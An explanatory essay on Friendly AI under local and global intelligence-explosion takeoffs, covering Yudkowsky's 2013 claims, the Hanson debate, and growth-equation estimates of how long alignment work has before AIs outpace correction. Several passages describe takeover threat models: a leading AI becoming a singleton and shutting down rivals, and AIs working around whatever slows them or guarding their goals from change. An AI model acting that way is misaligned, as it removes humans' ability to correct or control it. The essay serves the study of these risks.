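# Friendly AI in a local and in a global takeoff: what each requires of the lead project and of the other AIs

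## Friendly AI and the two kinds of takeoff

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humans and stay good in every successor it builds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is an early attempt to describe the design of such a machine. The capital F marks a technical term. A Friendly AI need not be personable, or even sentient according to the Alignment Forum's entry *friendly artificial intelligence*, as long as it promotes humane values. Around 2015, researchers began using the phrase "AI alignment" instead, and an aligned AI is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

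AI systems may one day do most of the work of improving AI, and each improvement would then help with the next. If this feedback loop is fast enough to produce years of progress in months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion, a takeoff or, in the older debate, "FOOM". The takeoff is local if the gains stay within one project that leaves all others far behind, and global if they spread across many AIs that trade improvements, with none far ahead. In 2013 Yudkowsky described in a short passage what each case would require for humans to do well.

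Greater intelligence does not by itself make an AI friendly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal. For example, a system that can work out how many paperclips each action would produce becomes a paperclip-seeking agent once someone connects its answers to motors. Human values are also too complex to capture in a short rule such as "make humans happy", so a good AI needs a great deal of information about what people care about. Nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to gather matter and energy and to keep its preferences from changing, so it could do humans great harm even without any goals that concern them. Designers therefore face two problems: building an AI whose preferences stay fixed while it rewrites itself, and getting human values, or an idealised form of them, into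 those preferences. Yudkowsky thinks both are soluble, though only "in difficult practice".

### Good's explosion and the returns on reinvestment

The fear that thinking machines would quickly take control is older than the phrase "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, finds it in Alan Turing in 1951. The timeline credits a first version of the feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, in 1959. Later writers cite Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow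 that left human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Yudkowsky thinks Good's condition is stricter than necessary, since an AI that is very good at computer science could set off an explosion while still poor at, say, charming people. He also thinks that Good's "unquestionably" overlooks the size of the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI, or a population of AIs, gets from putting its improved abilities back into AI research. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, for whom the key issue is a proportionality thesis, that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems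 it can design. If each step yields much less than the one before, the loop dies out however able the first machine was.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, to show how much a small difference in returns can matter. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and one starting neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, or twenty when k = 0.95. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

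Fermi's team raised k by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile, six inches at a time. After each step the count climbed and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, predicted that this time the count would not level off, and was right. With k now at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

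That growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from short-lived products of the fission, while the rest are prompt neutrons released by the fission itself. Without the late neutrons k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the reaction in the slow range because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, and that someone who assumes slow growth will stay slow is like a physicist who piles on bricks to see what happens.

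*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* traces the comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction to Yudkowsky's 2008 writing, and objects that self-improving AI does not have the nature of a chain reaction. Yudkowsky agrees. He offers the nuclear pile as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy, and he notes that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals may look for a way around whatever is slowing it down.

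He then sketches a future for each range of k. A k below 1 leads to an "intelligence fizzle". Most search problems grow exponentially, so each further step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power the previous step took. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back log(w). Reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. The sequence settles almost at once. Starting from w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Engineers in this future can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such machines get only logarithmically more done than one. Humans are also cheaper, and life goes on mostly as before.

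A k slightly above 1 gives "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but cautions that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their earnings and discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Machines would raise the growth rate, but growth would remain roughly exponential. No single AI would matter much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and the economy's doubling time would shrink gradually to somewhere between a month and a year. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

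A full intelligence explosion requires a prompt k far above 1. Humans have never reinvested the proceeds of farming, science and computing in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could invest in all of these. Yudkowsky also takes human evolution as a sign that the returns do not collapse, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. In his scenario, the first AI to get lasting returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more hardware. These gains are "prompt" because the AI need not wait for anyone to build a new chip factory. When they run out, the AI is capable enough to design molecular machinery and use it to make much faster processors.

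Yudkowsky warns against calling any of these futures good or bad in itself. He thinks larger returns make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand, because the AI's goals could make an intelligence explosion turn out very well or very badly.

### The 2008 debate and the two extremes

The number k can describe a single AI or a whole population of them, and the two values can differ. A single AI may gain enough from its own improvements to raise its k above 1. Or each AI may rely mostly on others' improvements, so that k exceeds 1 for the ecology of AIs (all the competing and trading systems, with the people and institutions around them) but not for any one AI.

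In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether to expect a local or a global takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which privately uses its own tools to improve them until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use such tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced nobody. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team with an AI should fare any better than UberTool.

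The next day Hanson listed factors that let the best competitor in a field pull far ahead of the rest. He called the post "Friendliness Factors", which implied that an outcome is unfriendly if a single competitor dominates. Yudkowsky replied that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been the right title. He used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's final values and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than every other could still be friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the post. Yudkowsky's later claims depend on distinguishing who ends up with the power from what values they hold.

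Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and neither conceded. In section 3.9 of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a pair of extremes. Hanson later likened the local scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot" in his book *Age of Em*, on a page that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

In the extremely local takeoff, there are few leading projects, and they keep most of their research secret. Their AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one is of little use to another. One project then finds a basic algorithmic improvement that raises its k above 1. Its AI spreads onto more and more hardware while remaining a single agent with coherent goals, and its abilities jump late in the process. A rival that was seven days behind can no longer catch up, and the leading AI can shut it down or restrict its growth.

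In an extremely global takeoff, a great many projects have AIs similar enough to trade code and algorithms freely. An AI gains more by selling an innovation to all the others than by using it alone, so few innovations stay secret. Projects that fall behind catch up because knowledge is cheap, and even the most powerful technologies appear gradually and in many places at once. The result is a lot of trade and no global coordination. Biological humans may well have no part in the growth, because new cognitive algorithms don't transfer to human brains.

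The local extreme ends in a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined this in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A friendly superintelligence, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. All of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilisation. A singleton could also form without a local takeoff, if independent powers all came to hold the same values.

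### Speed and locality

Whether a takeoff is fast or slow is a separate question from whether it is local or global. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a measure of speed from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the argument in later years. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This measure doesn't depend on how many projects share the growth. An economy of AIs that doubled every month, with no member far ahead, would be a fast and global takeoff. A takeoff could also conceivably be slow and local, much as the ancestors of humans pulled away from chimpanzees over millions of years because none of their genetic innovations reached the chimpanzees.

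The two questions are still related. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* associates slow takeoff with many actors, ordinary political muddle and time to test weaker systems. It associates fast takeoff with a single actor who has complete control but must have the theory of alignment ready in advance. Yudkowsky explains the connection with a deliberately absurd case in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence five seconds after the discovery. A runner-up could keep up only by finding the same trick within those five seconds. He concludes that returns that large produce a local takeoff almost regardless of the other conditions.

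### Four claims about what each takeoff requires

Right after the two extremes comes the passage in which Yudkowsky turns to what humans should want in each case. It contains four claims.

1. In a local takeoff, we mainly need the lead project (the project with the most capable AI at a given moment) to put enough effort into Friendly AI. The winner takes all. "Enough" refers to a threshold: the project has to do well enough, and being slightly better at it than the runner-up is not the aim.
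2. In a global takeoff, each friendly AI is an incremental gain. Humans get something even if only some of the AIs are friendly, and Yudkowsky carries the thought as far as one friendly AI in a million.
3. Even one friendly AI among many presupposes that someone, somewhere, has solved the technical problem before the ecology of AIs explodes.
4. Larger returns on reinvestment shorten the time window, that is, the time left to solve the problem before AIs are too capable for anyone to correct a mistake.

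The last two stand in a parenthesis, which Yudkowsky attached to the global case.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mostly because he expected returns large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about everything else. A lesser reason was that AI designs at the time differed so much that little could be transferred between them. Hanson had changed his view somewhat on this second point. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their source code, and Yudkowsky now called the global scenario "not completely unthinkable". He also allowed that policy might determine which scenario occurs. If the two outcomes are close enough together, a well-meaning project with a sufficient advantage in funding, computing power and talent could become a friendly singleton, even in a world that would otherwise have had a global takeoff.

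## How the returns on reinvestment set the time available

Yudkowsky's fourth claim is that larger returns on reinvestment shorten the time window. He did not derive it, but it can be derived from an equation that economists use for research of any kind. Ord (2026) applies this equation to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and shows where it misleads.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AIs can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let L be the research labour that goes into raising it. The equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, gives the rate at which A rises:

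dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The factor δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or getting in one another's way. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at λ = 0.5 it multiplies progress by only about 1.4. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so at β = 1 it halves.

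Once AIs do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many of them the available chips can run. It equals the computing power C times the efficiency A, and putting L = C · A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Doubling A now affects the growth rate in two ways. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

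Researchers usually report this balance as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the measurable form of Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at the same pace if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The difference e = λ − β is more convenient for calculating times. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both conventions, but other values can differ. For example, when λ = 1, a ratio of 2 corresponds to 1.5 in Ord's notation.

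Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. One loop runs from known methods to new ones and has strength 1 − β in Jones's equation. Another runs through the research that AIs do and has strength λ. Acceleration sustains itself if the sum exceeds 1, which again means λ > β. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, since the second loop may be too weak. The loops can also weaken along the way if AIs lack judgement about which ideas to pursue, or if the research runs short of data or of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are still too weak to sustain acceleration but are getting stronger.

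In this model, the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord points out that this is not the same as an explosion in intelligence. AIs could also work on making their successors smarter, and the fastest route presumably combines both kinds of improvement, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### From growth to a time window

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at rate g. Later its growth rate is g · A^e, so a small increase dA takes a time of dA/(g · A^(1+e)). Adding up these times from 1 to M gives the time T that the AIs need to become M times as efficient:

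T = (1 − M^(−e)) / (e · g)

When e = 0, growth is exponential and T = ln M / g. If M is the gain at which AIs become too capable for anyone to correct a mistake, T is the time available, counted from full automation. Nobody knows where that point is. The illustration here uses M = 1,000, λ = 1, and an initial growth rate that would double efficiency every six months.

| r | β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
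|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 8.4 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 6 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 2 weeks | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 week | 1.4 years |

These figures quantify Yudkowsky's fourth claim. A larger e raises the growth rate at every level of A above 1, so each stage of growth takes less time. Most of the reduction comes at low returns. Raising r from 0.7 to 1 shortens the window by 26 years, while raising it from 1.6 to 2 shortens it by about five months.

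High returns also make the exact location of the point of no correction less important. At r = 1, moving it from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain doubles the window to ten years. At r = 2, the same change adds about 16 days. For the same reason, the AIs are weak for most of the window when returns are high. At r = 2, a tenfold gain takes just under a year, and going from there to a thousandfold gain takes less than five months.

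The starting rate g, which depends on computing power, also affects the window. With λ = 1, doubling the number of chips halves the window at every value of r. But more chips don't change r, so they can't turn a process that fizzles into one that explodes, at least in this model.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) run a similar calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use λ − β = 0.39, the average of central estimates from three areas of AI research, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. On those figures, a thousandfold gain takes roughly a year and a half. The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data.

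### The loop turns in steps

For any r above 1, the smooth equation predicts that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. At r = 2 this happens after 1.44 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and limits such as the available data or the physics of chips would presumably stop the growth first. He objects instead to the equation's more basic assumption that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to research. The time this cycle takes is the generation time.

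Ord rewrites the growth equation so that efficiency rises in jumps, and the time between jumps (the generation time) can vary. Each jump is finite, so efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum. He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. In the model, AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and every doubling of computer speed doubles the AIs' own working speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years.

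Generation times that shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum, so a system with such generation times never reaches infinite ability in finite time, even if it multiplies its ability by 2^A every generation. Another system could gain less each generation (1, then 1/2, then 1/3) and still reach infinite ability in finite time if its generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Ord concludes that shrinking generation times drive this kind of growth and that larger gains per generation cannot replace them.

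This affects the time available well before anything becomes infinite. In the table, the tenth doubling at r = 2 takes a week, but according to Chan and colleagues, a training run can currently take three months or more. If each turn of the loop takes three months and doubles efficiency, ten doublings take 2.5 years, however high r is. The time could be shorter if later turns bring more than one doubling. Suppose the growth equation runs in three-month steps, and the AIs at the start of each step determine the whole gain of that step. A thousandfold gain then takes 6 years at r = 1, 3.5 years at r = 1.3 and 2.5 years at r = 2, compared with 5.0, 2.5 and 1.4 years under smooth growth. At r = 2, the last of the ten steps multiplies efficiency by more than eight, so people would have three months to prepare for a much larger jump than any before it.

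*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit by a different calculation. It models AI research as a loop in which an improvement leads to better research after a delay τ. Its reproduction number R, which is much like Yudkowsky's k, compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. For the growth equation above, R is λ/β, the same as r. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of R per delay (a rate of ln R / τ), however many chips and researchers the project has. Faster growth would require a shorter delay or a larger R.

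Ord lists improvement loops with very different generation times. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve as well. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could avoid long training runs by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, or by making training itself more efficient. Three months is therefore not a fixed floor. If the loop took one month, ten doublings would take ten months, and in the r = 2 case the floor would only begin to matter at about the sixth doubling.

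Ord thinks growth will probably accelerate while AIs take over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would be exponential and very fast, and it would finally plateau. This process could still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

The growth equation is also optimistic in assuming that doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The number of researchers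 who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing up the work and combining the results.

Trammell considers three cases. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual equation holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology they serve, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research, so an r estimated from the past, when researchers were comparatively scarce, could make the time available look shorter than it will be.

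### An explosion can start early

The calculations so far measure the time available from the point when AIs do all of AI research. High returns also shorten the time before the loop can sustain itself, because less capable AIs are then enough to sustain it.

In section 3.10 of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how capable an AI has to be to start an intelligence explosion. He compares natural selection with human engineering. Natural selection works without foresight or understanding, but it produced human intelligence through trial and error over an enormous number of organisms. Human engineers understand far more and try far fewer designs. An AI could fall between the two. It could be much less intelligent than a human computer scientist but make many more improvements, and search more cleverly than natural selection does. Unlike natural selection, it could also use each improvement to help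 find the next.

AIs may be unable to do much to improve themselves until they are good enough to do real computer science, which would leave human researchers to do nearly all the work before then. Yudkowsky compares such AIs to mice, which would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. As an upper limit on the ability needed, he imagines a machine equivalent of John von Neumann, running faster and in more copies than any previous team of AI designers. If that machine could not build something better than itself, humans could not either. His median estimate is well below this limit and well above an improved version of the optimisation programs of 2013. He adds that a Friendly AI project would have to start self-improvement later, because it would not let its AI make certain changes until the AI understood itself well enough to show that they preserve its goals.

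In Burtsev's model, only part of the possible gain from better AIs gets through the development process, because some of their ideas fail tests, wait for human review or never make it into the next system. If r is the return on reinvestment when everything gets through, the loop becomes self-amplifying once the fraction that actually gets through exceeds 1/r. This threshold is 77% at r = 1.3 and 50% at r = 2. It does not correspond to any particular level of capability, and humans may still be doing much of the work when AI research crosses it.

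People could easily miss that moment. Burtsev finds that just above the threshold, amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary acceleration. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics of growth that no measurement over a limited period can show for certain whether a process will explode, and that near the threshold small differences in the returns have large consequences later. In the illustration above, efficiency one year after full automation has risen 3.0-fold at r = 0.7, 4-fold at r = 1 and 5.3-fold at r = 1.3. Measures of AI progress are rough enough that people could confuse these three cases, yet the time left before a thousandfold gain is 30 years in the first, 4 years in the second and a year and a half in the third.

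### What has to fit into the window

Whether 2.5 years is enough depends on how much of the remaining work on Friendly AI the AIs can speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) calls the problem asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people and many institutions do not. A tenfold speedup of this kind would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology developed at its usual pace, whereas a tenfold speedup of everything would only make the same events happen sooner. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

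Some alignment research can speed up, but the rest may not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper, drew this distinction in a 2022 post, *a note about differential technological development*. Many people can share some of the work. His clearest example is studying the behaviour and inner workings of an existing AI, since a large team can make many observations at once. Other work, in which he includes the search for a theoretical understanding of minds, has to happen in sequence because each step depends on an insight from the one before.

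Soares illustrates the difference with a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many researchers there are. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the 25-year pieces. If something brings it two years closer, they can't be finished in time, even if the same development completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who defend work that advances both AI capabilities and alignment by saying that it helps alignment more.

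AI labour changes the first part of this calculation a great deal. Suppose the AIs working on alignment start equal to 100 human researchers, their output grows in proportion to A, and 900 researcher-years of work can be divided as finely as necessary. A constant workforce of 100 would need nine years. The growing AI workforce finishes inside the window in all three cases, taking 1.9 years at r = 1, 1.6 years at r = 1.3 and 1.2 years at r = 2.

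But the margin shrinks as returns rise, from about three years to about two months. Part of the reason is that higher returns reduce the total supply of AI labour as well as the time, because when each doubling takes less research, the AIs do less work before reaching any given level of capability. Before a thousandfold gain, an AI workforce that grows with A does as much work as its starting members would do in 720 years if r = 1, 190 years if r = 1.3 and 44 years if r = 2. A project that wants a certain amount of alignment work from its AIs before that point must therefore assign a larger share of them to it if returns are high.

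Faster AIs may speed up work that has to happen in sequence, but more AIs do not. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the production of new insights as one long chain of thought, which extra copies of an AI do not shorten. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human could get through a year of this chain in a few days. The takeoff would then be fast in calendar time but slow from the AI's point of view.

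Some steps don't involve thinking at all. If a theory needs testing on a newly trained model, the next step has to wait for the training run, and if humans want to check a result themselves, it has to wait for them. Let S be the years of thinking that the sequential work would take a human, v the speed of the AIs compared with a human, and W the waiting time. The work takes S/v + W years, and it is done in time only if this is less than T. The number of AIs does not appear anywhere. With S = 25, one of the long pieces in Soares's toy model, and the smooth windows from the first table, the results are:

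| How the sequential work proceeds | Time needed | Values of r in the table at which it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of AIs, thinking at human speed | 25 years | 0.7 |
| AIs thinking 20 times as fast | 1.25 years | all |
| 20 times as fast, with eight three-month training runs in a row | 3.25 years | 0.7 and 1 |
| 100 times as fast, with the same runs | 2.25 years | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 100 times as fast, with the same runs and six months of human review | 2.75 years | 0.7 and 1 |

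AI labour can thus make up for a great deal of missing thought, even thought that has to happen in sequence if the AIs are fast, but waiting is harder to make up for. Once the AIs think 100 times as fast as humans, thinking takes only three months of the 2.75 years and waiting takes the other 2.5 years, so making the AIs faster still would save at most three months.

However, the same obstacles also slow the explosion. If alignment has to wait for training runs, so does the next generation of AI. With three-month steps, the window at r = 1.3 is 3.5 years, which is now long enough for the last row of the table, but at r = 2 it is 2.5 years, which is still too short. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also applies its argument about serial insight to new AI architectures and training methods, and Trammell's limits on dividing up research apply to all research. So sequential work does not by itself make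 alignment fall behind. Alignment falls behind if it needs more sequential steps than improving AI does, or if its steps take longer.

There are reasons to expect both. The existing methods for building AI may be enough to start an explosion without any deep new insight, while alignment may still lack its basic theory. Human review also slows down alignment, and a project can skip it when it only wants a more capable AI. Under Soares's post, one commenter objects that his examples of sequential work come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as rapid wartime progress shows. Someone replying in the thread agrees that this is true of problems people know how to specify, but argues that alignment has not reached that stage. Once it does, they say, many engineers could work on it at the same time.

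Another commenter doubts that a complete theory is necessary. Practical methods may be good enough to align AIs of about human ability, and those AIs could help develop methods for aligning their successors. Researchers would then never have to solve the whole problem at once, as long as alignment stays ahead of capabilities. The commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity" and expects a takeoff that lasts years. The argument has force because this approach would divide much of the sequential work into shorter pieces that AIs could do.

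The time available also differs for each generation of AI. At r = 2 in the smooth model, the AIs and their human overseers have about five months to prepare for the first doubling of efficiency and one week to prepare for the tenth. Anyone who relies on AIs to align their successors therefore has to care as much about the generation time as about the total time. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for initial training and for the training that follows it.

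## What has been measured about the returns and the pace of safety research

The times in the last section depend on r, which nobody can observe directly because AIs have never done all of AI research. Economists estimate it from years when humans did the research. Over a period of steady progress, the growth equation implies that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled four times while efficiency doubled five times, r is 1.25.

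### Estimates from human research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives such estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers, and efficiency by how much less computing power developers needed each year to train a model to the same performance. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In an endnote, Chan and colleagues, who based their tenfold speedup within 17 months on these figures, give 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above the threshold of 1.

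Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by a single company's staff and computing power. After late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency grew about threefold. They give computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. With that weighting, effort grew by 1.15 a year in natural logarithms and efficiency by 1.1, which gives an r of about 0.96.

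Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of efficiency growth, divides the pooled figure by the growth in staff at AI companies and gets 1.07. He also lists earlier results, including 0.83 for computer chess, from a 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Chess is a small field, but the ratings of chess programs measure progress far more precisely than any measure available for language models. The last column below shows the result of using each central estimate in the illustration from the previous section, with λ = 1 and an initial growth rate that would double efficiency every six months.

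| Data behind the estimate | r | Interval | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | 11 years |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | none given | 5.9 years |
| Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | 4.0 years |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | 2.7 years |
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | 1.5 years |

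The uncertainty within a row can be larger than the differences between rows. A thousandfold gain would take about 2,700 years at the bottom of Tadepalli's interval, which amounts to a fizzle, and 14 months at the top.

Errors in the data could make estimates of r too high or too low. A count of language papers misses work from other subfields that language models draw on. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true r is therefore higher, since effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than effort inside companies. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction. Software improved while computing power was also growing very fast, so some of the apparent gain from research may come from larger training runs. An explosion limited to existing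 chips would then have a lower r than the historical record suggests.

Even the rate of efficiency growth is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Replacing threefold with tenfold growth in the OpenAI calculation, with nothing else changed, raises r from 0.96 to 2.0.

The separate exponents are less credible than their ratio. The average λ across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still roughly right. Chan and colleagues nevertheless use 1.40 in their calculation, in which the tenfold speedup takes 17 months. With λ = 1 and the same r, it would take 23 months.

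### Whether computing power holds research back

All of these times assume that extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough additional researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, for instance by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Total research effort approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1, however many AIs are added.

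If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. All of their estimates then fall below 1, and the highest, for language models, drops to 0.63. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

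Even if limited computing power caps how much AI labour can speed up research, the speedup can still be dangerous. In the standard formula for combining labour and computing power, unlimited labour raises research effort by at most a factor of γ^(σ/(σ−1)), where γ is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a value equivalent to σ = 0.83 and concludes that unlimited superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

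Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allowed them up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models. A company with 2,000 human researchers would then have 10,000 times as much research labour. The next table shows the resulting research effort if labour and computing power each have a weight of one half.

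| σ | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 3,200 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

With λ = 1, these factors also apply to the initial pace of progress. At σ = 0.83, progress would not accelerate endlessly, but until ideas became noticeably harder to find, a decade of progress at the old pace would take eight months. For people who have to finish alignment research in time, that is not much better than an explosion. At σ = 0.5, they would hardly need to hurry more than they do now.

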